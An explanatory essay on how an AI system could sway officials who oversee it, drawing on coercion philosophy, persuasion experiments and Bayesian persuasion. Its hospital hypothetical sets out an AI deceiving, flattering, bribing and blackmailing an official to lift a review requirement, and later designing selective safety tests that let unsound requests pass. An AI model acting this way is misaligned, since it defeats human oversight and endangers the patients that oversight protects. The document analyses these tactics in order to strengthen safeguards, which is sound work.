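# Persuasion, deception, flattery, bribery and blackmail: how an AI could influence officials, and which safeguards apply

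## Five ways to influence an official without force

An official, in the broad sense, is anyone whose approval or refusal acts as a check on others. Officials include regulators, judges, auditors and the evaluators who test an AI system before its developer releases it. They serve oversight bodies, which are institutions that can inspect, refuse, halt or punish what an AI system or its developer does. Human control of AI depends a good deal on officials making the right decision when someone would prefer a different one. A lever is any way of changing an official's decision without physical force, and an AI system seeking approval could use several.

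*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) lists four things a person needs to oversee an AI system effectively: the power to intervene, access to the facts, the authority to act, and procedures to follow when something goes wrong. It also warns that an AI agent may present a confident story that encourages automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. An official can have all four things and still approve something she should refuse if someone has given her false information or a personal reason to ignore the problem.

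People already use AI systems against other people in some of these ways. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that people misuse AI to produce content for scams, fraud and blackmail, but that systematic data on how often this happens remain limited. An AI system that pressed its own request on an official, rather than a person's, would go beyond this kind of misuse.

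In a hypothetical case, an AI system maintains the software of a hospital network. A safety official has imposed one restriction: a human engineer must read each change before the system installs it on live machines. The system asks the official to lift the restriction.

The AI could argue truthfully, using true statements and reasons that the official can examine. For example, it could send her the past year's record, which shows that engineers read 400 changes and rejected three, and that urgent security repairs waited nine days on average to be read. It would include the three rejections and explain what would have happened had those changes gone live. Her ability to examine the argument, including by checking the figures against the record, matters as much as its truth.

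It could deceive her. It might falsely tell her that an outside laboratory has repeated its tests, or it might leave out the three rejections. Deception is deliberately causing a false belief, by a lie, a misleading truth or an omission. According to *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), even lying has no universally accepted definition, and the dictionary's version (a false statement made with the intention to deceive) has numerous problems. The same entry describes an open question about whether deception must aim at creating a false belief or may also consist in keeping someone from a true one. The wider definition is the useful one for officials, because someone who reviews applications depends mostly on what applicants choose to send her.

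An AI could flatter an official, for example by telling her that her last report was the clearest the agency has published and that someone of her judgement hardly needs an engineer to read every line. Flattery is praise or agreement given to win favour, whether or not it is deserved. It may lead her to trust the system more than its record warrants. Language models have a related fault called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or praise the user at the expense of accuracy.

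The system could offer to get her a vacant, well-paid advisory post with a supplier to the hospitals once the restriction is gone. A bribe is a private benefit offered to an official in return for an official decision, although statutes add other conditions. A reward given after the decision, with no prior agreement to exchange the two, is a gratuity.

The system could also threaten her. It can read the network's mail, and it has found messages showing that she owns undeclared shares in a rival supplier. It tells her that it will send the messages to her director on Friday unless she signs. Coercion is influencing someone by threatening harm if they refuse, and blackmail is coercion in which the threat is to reveal damaging information.

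The five methods differ in whether what the AI tells the official is true, whether they work through her own judgement of the request, and whether they change what she personally gains or loses.

Asking whether a statement is true separates truthful argument from deception, but it does not identify flattery, bribery or blackmail. Flattering praise may be deserved, and an advisory post offered as a bribe may be real. The secret in a blackmail message is usually true, since a false one would make a weaker threat. An AI system that never said anything false could still use all three methods, so honesty in the narrow sense is a poor guarantee of good behaviour towards officials.

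A better way to sort the cases is by how each affects the official's judgement. A truthful argument works through her judgement by giving her reasons to weigh. Deception also works through her judgement, since she may reason impeccably from the false information she has been given. Praise gives her a pleasant feeling about the system but no evidence about its software. A bribe or a threat changes her private stake in the answer, and can leave her opinion of the request unchanged.

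Selective truth falls between these definitions. It is influence through true statements chosen, or tests designed, to favour one conclusion. The system could report that it passed 98 out of 100 tests or that it failed two, and both reports would be true. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a similar medical example. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% fatality rate. One defence of choosing the favourable wording is that a speaker has to choose some wording. The entry replies with an analogy in which Jones cannot avoid bumping into other passengers on a crowded subway car, but this does not entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes.

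### Threats and offers

Bribery and blackmail both tie a private consequence to a public decision. What makes one an offer and the other a threat? The standard answer goes back to Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion, which Scott Anderson summarises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*. Somewhat simplified, Nozick held that P coerces Q when all of the following are true:

- P aims to keep Q from doing some action A.
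- P tells Q that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
- Q finds this credible.
- Q does not do A, and part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

In the hospital case, A is keeping the restriction in place.

Under the last condition of Nozick's account, the official has not been coerced if she takes the message about her shares straight to her director, because she did not give in. Anderson reports that this is apparently the majority view, though others define coercion by what the coercer does, whether or not it succeeds. An oversight body has good reason to adopt the minority view, because a system that fails to coerce one official can try another.

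Threats and offers have the same logical form, in which the speaker will do something if and only if the listener acts in a certain way. Anderson notes that "Your money or your life" is robbery when a man in an alley proposes it and may be a life-saving offer when a pharmaceutical company does. Telling them apart requires a baseline, which is the situation the listener would be in without the proposal. A threat would leave her worse off than the baseline, and an offer would not.

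The test compares the outcome that the listener likes less with the baseline. For the robber's victim, that outcome is keeping her money and suffering harm. People who keep their money do not normally suffer harm for it, so the robber is making a threat. For a travel agent's customer, it is paying nothing and getting no holiday. People who pay nothing normally get no holiday, so the agent is making an offer.

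When the system offers the official the advisory post, the outcome she likes less is refusing and not getting it. She did not have the post before, so this test counts the bribe as an offer. When the system threatens to send her messages to her director, the outcome she likes less is refusing and having her secret exposed. Officials do not normally have their secrets exposed for refusing a request, so the blackmail is a threat. A proposal can combine the two, with the post if she signs and exposure if she does not. Philosophers call this a throffer, and the test counts it as a threat.

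Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat can depend on what "normal" means. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does A. Kiener's *Coercion* explains that the proposal is an offer under a statistical baseline, because the slave would be better off than in the normally expected course of events. Under a moral baseline, which is the morally required course of events, it is a threat because nobody should be beating him at all. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. A similar case could arise in oversight if a developer's agents routinely leaked embarrassing stories about every regulator, and the developer promised one regulator a year without leaks if she approved its product. This would be an offer under the statistical baseline, but most people would rightly call it a threat.

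Harry Frankfurt raised a different objection, which the ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) explains with the example of a merchant. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer and hasn't threatened anyone. If a company that has always hired retiring regulators lets it be known that it will now hire only the friendly ones, the baseline test doesn't clearly show whether this is a threat or a poorer offer.

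Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion Anderson treats as the standard work, uses a moral baseline, on which a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be. Blackmail fits this definition awkwardly, since reporting a real offence is normally permissible. Wertheimer adds that a threat coerces only someone who has no reasonable choice but to give in. A person threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but if the demand is to commit murder, refusing may still be a reasonable choice. It is also not obvious that an official who risks the safety of hospital patients to save her career has no reasonable choice.

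David Zimmerman thought that an offer can coerce too. In his example, an employer offers starvation wages to a destitute islander while preventing anyone from building a boat to leave. Joel Feinberg went further and allowed that an offer coerces whenever refusing it means an unacceptable consequence, whoever caused the predicament. On Feinberg's view, a briber who offers to pay for the life-saving treatment of an official's child may be coercing the official. Anderson, in the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suspects that the dispute with Zimmerman is more verbal than substantive, because the interference with the boats is what coerces the islander. That seems correct, and it means that an ordinary bribe to an official who could comfortably live without it is only an offer, not coercion.

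A warning differs from a threat in that the speaker claims no control over the harm. For example, the system might warn the official that a journalist is about to find her messages. If no such journalist exists, the system has deceived the official but not coerced her. Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that a credible bluff threat is likely to be more wrongful than a deliberately false warning about some other source of harm, and wrongful in a different way.

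### Is manipulation a kind of persuasion?

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, considers it important and difficult to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, coercion and physical force. Philosophers typically contrast manipulation with rational persuasion and with coercion. According to Joseph Raz, coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation perverts the way she reaches decisions.

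Researchers who test AI systems often define these terms differently from the philosophers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. It classes manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion, and deception as a special case of manipulation. Much of the disagreement is about what to call "persuasion", since both groups distinguish rational persuasion, which offers evidence that the listener can scrutinise, from influence that undermines her scrutiny.

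Even with clear definitions, it is hard to tell which method changed someone's mind. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants rated their belief about a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that had a hidden goal, and rated it again. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. They called their measure of success "persuasive efficacy" because a change of mind might come from honest or manipulative tactics. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success. If the cause is hard to identify in a controlled experiment, an auditor who learns only that an official changed her mind can infer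 very little about which method changed it.

Flattery is the hardest case for theories of manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, but praise is seldom hidden. Other writers define it as tricking someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an unsuitable emotion, which praise need not do. Still others see it as pressure short of coercion, but praise exerts little pressure. Condemning every influence that works on something other than reason would be too broad, because it would include dressing up for a job interview, which nobody calls manipulation.

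According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Noggle more recently proposed that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. His account sensibly counts praise as manipulation if it leads the hospital official to overrate her own judgement, but not if she enjoys it and then discounts it. On Michael Klenk's account, a manipulator influences someone while disregarding whether the method reveals any reasons to them. This may suit software even better, because one could apply it to a sycophantic model without first settling whether the model intends to deceive anybody.

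The most practical usage treats manipulation as any influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. This covers deception and some flattery. It does not cover bribery and blackmail, for Raz's reason, which is that they change the official's options and can leave her reasoning intact.

### The official's decision as a sum

A little arithmetic shows where each lever acts. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it does not measure how real officials decide. Let p be the chance, as the official sees it, that the request is sound. Let G be the gain to the public if it is sound and L the loss to the public if it is not. Let b be any private benefit she gets for approving, and t any private harm she avoids by approving. She approves if

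pG − (1 − p)L + b + t > 0

If p = 0.6, G = 10 and L = 30, with no bribe and no threat, the sum is 6 − 12 = −6. She refuses, even though she thinks the request is probably sound, because the loss from a mistake would be three times the gain from a success. With b and t at zero, the condition becomes p > L/(G + L), which is 30/40, or 0.75. This is her approval threshold, the level her estimate of p must exceed for approval to be the right decision.

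An argument or a lie that raises p to 0.8 changes the sum to 8 − 6 = +2, and she approves. A bribe or a threat worth 7 to her leaves p at 0.6 and changes the sum to −6 + 7 = +1, so she also approves. Flattery adds nothing to the sum directly, but it can raise p if she comes to like the system and so takes its claims on trust.

The table also shows the expected value to the public, which the official's own calculation leaves out. It assumes that the honest argument supplies real evidence for 0.8, that the evidence in every other row supports only 0.6, and that the flattery raises her estimate as much as the lie does.

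| Lever | Her estimate p | Private stake (b + t) | Her sum | Expected value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful argument | 0.8 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Deception | 0.8 | 0 | +2 | −6 |
| Flattery | 0.8 | 0 | +2 | −6 |
| Bribe | 0.6 | 7 | +1 | −6 |
| Blackmail | 0.6 | 7 | +1 | −6 |

The value of t is the harm exposure would do to the official, multiplied by how much approving reduces the probability of exposure. If the harm is 10 and approving cuts the probability from 0.9 to 0.2, then t is 7. But the blackmailer still has the secret after she approves. If she thinks the probability that he will use it anyway is 0.5, t falls to 4, the sum is −2, and she refuses.

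She may also doubt that the blackmailer will act if she refuses. Once the target has defied a threat, carrying it out typically achieves nothing, as Anderson observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications for theories of coercion*. Threats can still be credible when the coercer gains a reputation by carrying them out, or when he loses almost nothing by doing so. Nuclear powers, which would lose an enormous amount, need a system that takes the decision out of human hands, for instance by automating it. A software agent can make its threat credible because it loses almost nothing by sending a saved email and can schedule the email in advance so that only her signature cancels it.

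Bribes have a credibility problem of their own. Thomas Hobbes argued that whoever does their part of a bargain first has no assurance that the other side will do theirs, unless some power can compel it. An official who lifts the restriction in May in exchange for a post that begins in September has to trust the briber to provide it.

The model also omits an effect that favours the honest side. Offering a bribe is itself evidence against the system, because a system with a good case would have little need to pay. Suppose that the offer lowers the official's estimate from 0.6 to 0.4. Her sum before the bribe is now 4 − 18 = −14, and a bribe worth 7 raises it only to −7. The same reasoning applies to a threat, perhaps more strongly, since an AI system that blackmails its overseer gives her a very good reason to keep it restricted.

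### Who knows that the decision is wrong

The bribed official and the blackmailed official still put p at 0.6. By their own estimate, approval leaves the public worse off by 6, and they approve anyway. They know that the decision is wrong, and either of them could report what happened. The bribed official would then lose her reward and might have to admit that she had listened to the offer, and the blackmailed official would bring on the exposure she was trying to avoid. But at least one human knows that something improper took place, and an oversight body can try to make it easier for her to report it.

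A frightened person may be unable to weigh a threat at all. Frankfurt held that a threat is coercive only if it arouses a desire so powerful that it moves the victim whether or not she thinks it reasonable to comply. Anderson argues more moderately in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that many people respond to threats deliberately and rationally, so most claims to reduced responsibility must rest on showing that giving in was justified. He adds that the standard by which others judge the victim also affects the coercer. Judging victims leniently makes it more reasonable for them to give in, while judging them strictly makes them less likely to yield and threats less worth making. An oversight body could therefore be strict with officials who grant an approval under blackmail but lenient about the secret used against them, so that an official who reports the blackmail message loses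 as little as possible.

A higher salary, a background check or a longer prison sentence for corruption would not help against deception, because the deceived official is already trying to do the right thing. She believes that p is 0.8, calculates a sum of +2, and approves in good faith. She has nothing to report, because nothing seems wrong to her.

The line is somewhat less clear in practice. An official who has accepted the advisory post may convince herself that the request was sound all along, and a flattered official may be partly aware of the flattery. The persuaded official and the deceived official are the two that no interview can tell apart, because both will sincerely say that the evidence looked good enough. To find out whether it was, somebody has to check the hospital's records and count the rejected changes.

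## Truthful argument: AI systems against expert human persuaders

An AI system that gives an official true statements and reasons she can examine is doing what any applicant should do. But it might argue so much better than a human applicant that officials would agree with it more often than they should. Two large sets of experiments have measured how well language models argue, but the participants were members of the British public, not officials.

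### What makes a language model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after exchanging text messages with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model which side to argue on one of 707 issues. They compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

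Conversations with a model, which lasted nine minutes on average, were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

The researchers also varied the models and their instructions. The table shows how many points each change added to the persuasive effect. Post-training is the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

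| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.59 |
| Newer post-training (two versions of GPT-4o) | 3.50 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

The second model in the third row learned from 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model chose one. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Safeguards at a few leading developers would therefore not be enough to keep persuasive systems away from officials.

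Personalisation made surprisingly little difference. In one version, the model knew the participant's initial opinion and her reasons for holding it. In others, the researchers trained models on data that included age, gender and party. Each method made the models less than one point more persuasive. If this holds for officials, a dossier on an official's life would add little to an argument, though a blackmailer would need one.

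Persuasiveness seems to have depended mainly on the number of factual claims. Of eight strategies, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, while telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. When the newer GPT-4o was told to supply facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. It made 22 claims per conversation, of which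 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one in the average condition.

The inaccurate claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model told to produce many facts probably runs out of good ones.

### Debaters and fundraisers

None of this research compared the models with skilled persuaders. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments. It remained unclear whether an AI system could beat skilled, highly motivated persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which covers four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government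 body, supported the work.

Three of the experiments used the same method as before, with ten questions of British policy. Participants talked either to one of several leading models or to a human, and nobody told them which. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. The human persuaders came from five groups:

- Random laypeople were ordinary workers from Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants.
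- Selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament.
- Elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions to argue and did about eight hours of paid research.
- Coached debaters were 43 of the same people, after eight more hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.
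- Professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

All groups except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
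| Coached debaters | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from the experiment they took part in, and the other figures pool all three experiments. After allowing for chance, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% in the groups who talked to humans.

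The fourth experiment involved real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. Canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, increased it by 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation decision.

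The AI systems wrote replies of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To test whether this explained why the AI systems won, the researchers made some of them write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The limits changed length and speed together, so this does not prove that the number of claims was responsible. But within the human groups, too, people who made more claims tended to persuade better.

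The format may have somewhat exaggerated the AI systems' lead. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A lobbyist writing to a regulator, by contrast, has weeks to prepare and can attach as many pages as she likes.

### How much of it was truthful argument?

Not all of the claims were true, and participants had little chance to examine them.

About a fifth of the claims in the 2025 experiments were inaccurate. Participants in the later experiments could hardly tell when a persuader was less accurate. Their feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. Some of the inaccurate claims may have been mistakes rather than deception, but mistakes can mislead an official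 just as much.

The claims also came too fast for anyone to check. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims amount to one every 23 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims might persuade better, including that listeners treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

The models also argued whichever side the researchers assigned to them, so most of what these experiments measured is selective truth mixed with some falsehood. A method that works equally well for both sides raises an official's confidence in bad requests as easily as in good ones. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,724 Americans and found that the models could persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

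Inaccurate claims persuaded no better than accurate ones. An AI system with a sound case and plenty of evidence should therefore be about as persuasive without inaccurate claims, which is encouraging for developers who want their systems to be honest.

### From paid participants to officials

The experts in these experiments tried to persuade volunteers from an online survey panel, who risked nothing by being wrong. An official has expertise, staff, time and records, as well as a reputation to protect, and each of these could change the result.

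Knowledge of the issue seems to reduce the AI systems' lead over human persuaders a little. The lead was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This is the closest evidence the experiments offer about professionals, but a well-informed member of the public still knows much less than an inspector with twenty years' experience of hospital software. The figures also compare AI with human persuaders, so they do not show how much knowledge protects people from persuasion in general.

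Delay probably helps more. Participants gave their new ratings immediately after the conversation, when the effect was strongest, but an official can wait before deciding. If the effect on her faded at the rate in the 2025 experiments, waiting a month after the last conversation would remove more than half of it. However, the system might talk to her again the next day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

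An oversight body can also decide how applicants make their case. It can refuse live discussion and ask for a ten-page submission, which its staff divide among themselves. The researchers similarly limited the AI systems to human length and speed, which brought the systems down to the level of very good human debaters, whom oversight bodies have long experience of dealing with.

The hospital example gives a rough idea of whether a shift of 13 points would change a decision, although agreement on a survey is not an estimate of probability. The official in that example thought the request had a 0.6 chance of being sound, and she would approve it only if that chance exceeded 0.75. An increase of 13 points takes her to 0.73, so she still refuses. The estimated maximum of 15.9 points takes her to just under 0.76, so she approves. Effects of this size can change the decision in close cases, but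 not when the official thinks a request is hopeless. An AI system that made thousands of requests would have plenty of close cases among them.

The official's reputation gives her a reason to be careful that the participants didn't have. It also gives her a reason to refuse sound requests, since people tend to blame an official for allowing an accident but not for delaying a repair.

### The sceptics

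Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research organisation CNRS, thinks people are much harder to influence than we usually assume. In a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he made an evolutionary argument that people must have ways of checking what others tell them, because listeners would have stopped listening if communication had not benefited them on average. He calls these mechanisms "open vigilance". He believes people err more often by rejecting accurate information than by accepting false information.

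Mercier did not expect AI to change this. He argued that attention limits persuasion, because there are already more articles than anyone can read. Even if an AI system wrote a more persuasive book than any human author, hardly anyone would read it. He expected any gain to come from personalisation, because an author who could talk to each reader could answer that reader's objections. The 2025 experiments partly support him. Data about the listener added almost nothing, but conversation, which lets the model answer objections, was much more persuasive than a fixed text. Mercier said he did not know much about language models, and he was speaking before either set of experiments came out.

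His point about attention seems right for the general public, since voters can ignore an article, but it doesn't protect officials, who have to read applications as part of their job.

Mercier also argues that trust ultimately depends on whose reputation suffers if the information turns out to be false. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) accepts this for human speakers but denies that it carries over to machines. A person who speaks fluently and confidently but is often wrong loses credibility over time, so listeners can treat fluency and confidence as some evidence of reliability. Developers train a model towards what readers prefer, and it can sound just as trustworthy without facing that loss. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, similarly proposes that the training that makes these systems useful may also get them past our vigilance,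 a hypothesis that still needs testing.

This reply has less force where an official deals with the same system every day and her agency keeps a record of what it has said, because the record gives the system something like a reputation. But somebody still has to check the claims, and at 20 minutes each, the 37 claims from one conversation take about 12 hours. Suppose she checks five at random. If 30% of the claims are inaccurate, she has about an 83% chance of finding at least one that is. If only one claim is false, and the decision depends on it, her chance of finding it is 5 in 37, or 14%. Spot checks will therefore usually miss the falsehoods of a system that rarely makes false claims. After a year of accurate claims, she may also stop checking.

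In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They think humans are already close to the limit of what is possible in some tasks, including persuasion. They also criticise the usual tests, in which participants lose nothing by changing their minds or donate only a small bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily.

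*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, lists this prediction among those that events have falsified or soon will. That seems premature. The AI systems did beat trained people, which counts against the claim that humans are near the limit of persuasion. But a gift of 21 pence to Save the Children is the sort of test that Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised, and rating a policy more highly requires no sacrifice.

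Their prediction could be correct and still give an oversight body little reassurance. An official who approves an unsound request usually loses nothing herself, at least until something goes wrong. The hospital's patients bear the losses. Self-interest, which may stop a person from handing over her savings, does much less to stop her from signing a form.

The evidence so far suggests that AI systems have a real but limited advantage over expert human persuaders. The best AI systems moved people by about 14 points, compared with about 10 for the best human group, and they lost that lead when they had to write like humans. That looks more like the skill of a very fast, well-read debater than an ability to talk anyone into anything. Larger models may not change this much, since ten times more computing power added only 1.59 points. Better post-training might, and nobody knows how far it could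 go.

### Why a ban would weaken oversight

Laws and codes of conduct forbid officials to take bribes, but no sensible safeguard forbids them to listen to true statements and good reasons, because their job is to decide on that basis. Rules can reasonably govern when and how an applicant argues, for example by setting a page limit.

A ban on argument by AI systems would have a drawback even if it worked perfectly. In the hospital example, if honest evidence justified lifting the restriction, the official would never see it, and urgent security repairs would still be delayed. The system that maintains the software may also be the first to detect that a restriction does harm or that a safety test has a fault, and officials need to hear about both.

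Mercier told 80,000 Hours that chimpanzees generally ignore someone who points to help them find something, because they live among others whom they have little reason to trust. This makes them hard to fool, but they also miss whatever the person was pointing at. In Mercier's account of vigilance, humans can accept far more information because they check it. An oversight body that refused to hear any AI system would be hard for those systems to fool, but it would also miss any useful information they offered.

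A ban would probably not work perfectly either. *Artificial Influence* (2023) considers prohibiting persuasive AI, identifying AI agents, building truthful AI and legal remedies, and concludes that none of these responses is airtight. An applicant could have an AI system write the argument and then sign it herself. Requiring her to label it as AI-generated might not help much, since Hackenburg and colleagues point to research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

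It makes more sense to let the system argue under conditions in which the official can examine its claims. She can ask for a short written case with a source for each claim, have a colleague check the claims her decision depends on, and wait before deciding. These measures would catch many inaccurate claims and slow down the rest. They would be less effective against a submission that contains only true statements but omits the three rejected changes.

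## Selective truth: the prosecutor and the judge

Checking claims against the record exposes false ones, but it does not help when every claim is true and the applicant has chosen which evidence to submit. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, proved that selected evidence can sway even a careful official who knows who chose it and why. In their example, a prosecutor who never lies sways a judge who reasons perfectly and knows the prosecutor's aim.

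### Convicting 60 people when 30 are guilty

The judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty. She considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He cannot pay or threaten the judge, but he designs the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. The law then requires him to report the full result.

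Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The judge acquits all 100 if there is no investigation, and convicts only the 30 guilty defendants if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant, and each innocent one with probability 3/7. It therefore incriminates 3/7 × 70 = 30 innocent people along with the 30 guilty, and the judge convicts all 60.

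Bayes' rule shows why she convicts. The probability that an incriminated defendant is guilty is

P(guilty | incriminated) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

This just meets her threshold. For the other 40 defendants, the probability of guilt is 0, because the investigation never clears a guilty person. Her average belief is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before the investigation. Under Bayes' rule the average must stay the same, but the prosecutor can choose how the judge's beliefs spread around it.

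The prosecutor could not incriminate any more innocent people without losing his convictions. If he raised the probability of incriminating an innocent person from 3/7 to 4/7, the investigation would incriminate 40 innocent people alongside the 30 guilty. The probability that an incriminated person was guilty would fall to 30/70, or 43%, and the judge would acquit everyone.

The method works because the prosecutor loses nothing by completely clearing those 40 people, whom the judge would have acquitted anyway, and clearing them makes the other 60 look more likely to be guilty. Discounting the evidence for the prosecutor's bias doesn't help the judge, because the 50% figure already accounts for how the investigation was designed.

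By her own standard, the judge does no worse with the prosecutor's evidence than with no investigation. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases if she acquits everyone, and also in 70 if she follows the evidence (30 guilty people convicted and 40 innocent people acquitted). But with a perfect investigation, she would have reached the right verdict in all 100. Anyone who thinks convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty will also consider the 30 wrongful convictions a serious harm.

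A judge who shares that view will have a higher threshold, which reduces the prosecutor's advantage but does not remove it. At a threshold of 90%, the prosecutor's best investigation still produces about 33 convictions. Robertson finds that the prosecutor benefits even when the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, as long as he does not underestimate her aversion.

### The same method with a safety test

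The hospital official thought the system's request had a 0.6 chance of being sound, and her approval threshold was 0.75. Suppose the developer designs a safety test that every sound request passes, along with half of the unsound ones. The probability of passing is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so a request that passes has a 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 chance of being sound. If she approves requests that exactly meet her threshold, as Kamenica and Gentzkow assume, she approves 80% of such requests although only 60% are sound.

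| Safety test | Approvals per 100 requests | Unsound requests approved | Average value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The developer's best test | 80 | 20 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 0 |
| A perfect test | 60 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

A perfect test would be worth 6 to the public, and the developer's test is worth nothing.

Such a test need not look suspicious. Suppose unsound systems tend to fail on old machines. The developer could run most of its trials on new machines, include just enough old ones to expose half of the unsound systems, and then truthfully report which machines it used and what happened.

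An AI system that chose its own tests could do the same, and might be better than its developer at predicting which ones it would pass. In the original example, by contrast, the prosecutor knows no more about the defendant's guilt than the judge does. If the official suspects that the system can predict where it will fail, she should treat its choice of tests as a clue to its weaknesses and ask why it included so few old machines.

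The advantage depends partly on the official having only two options. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a lobbyist who commissions a study to influence a politician's choice of policy on a continuous scale. The lobbyist does best by funding either a fully revealing study or none at all, depending on how closely his preferences follow the facts. An oversight body that could lift a restriction gradually, for instance one ward at a time, might therefore give applicants less reason to design a test that only just persuades.

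### What the prosecutor needs

The example assumes that the prosecutor commits to an investigation in advance and that the judge knows its design. This is realistic in some fields. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that before a drug trial starts, companies must submit its design to the US Food and Drug Administration, and that departing from the design invalidates the study.

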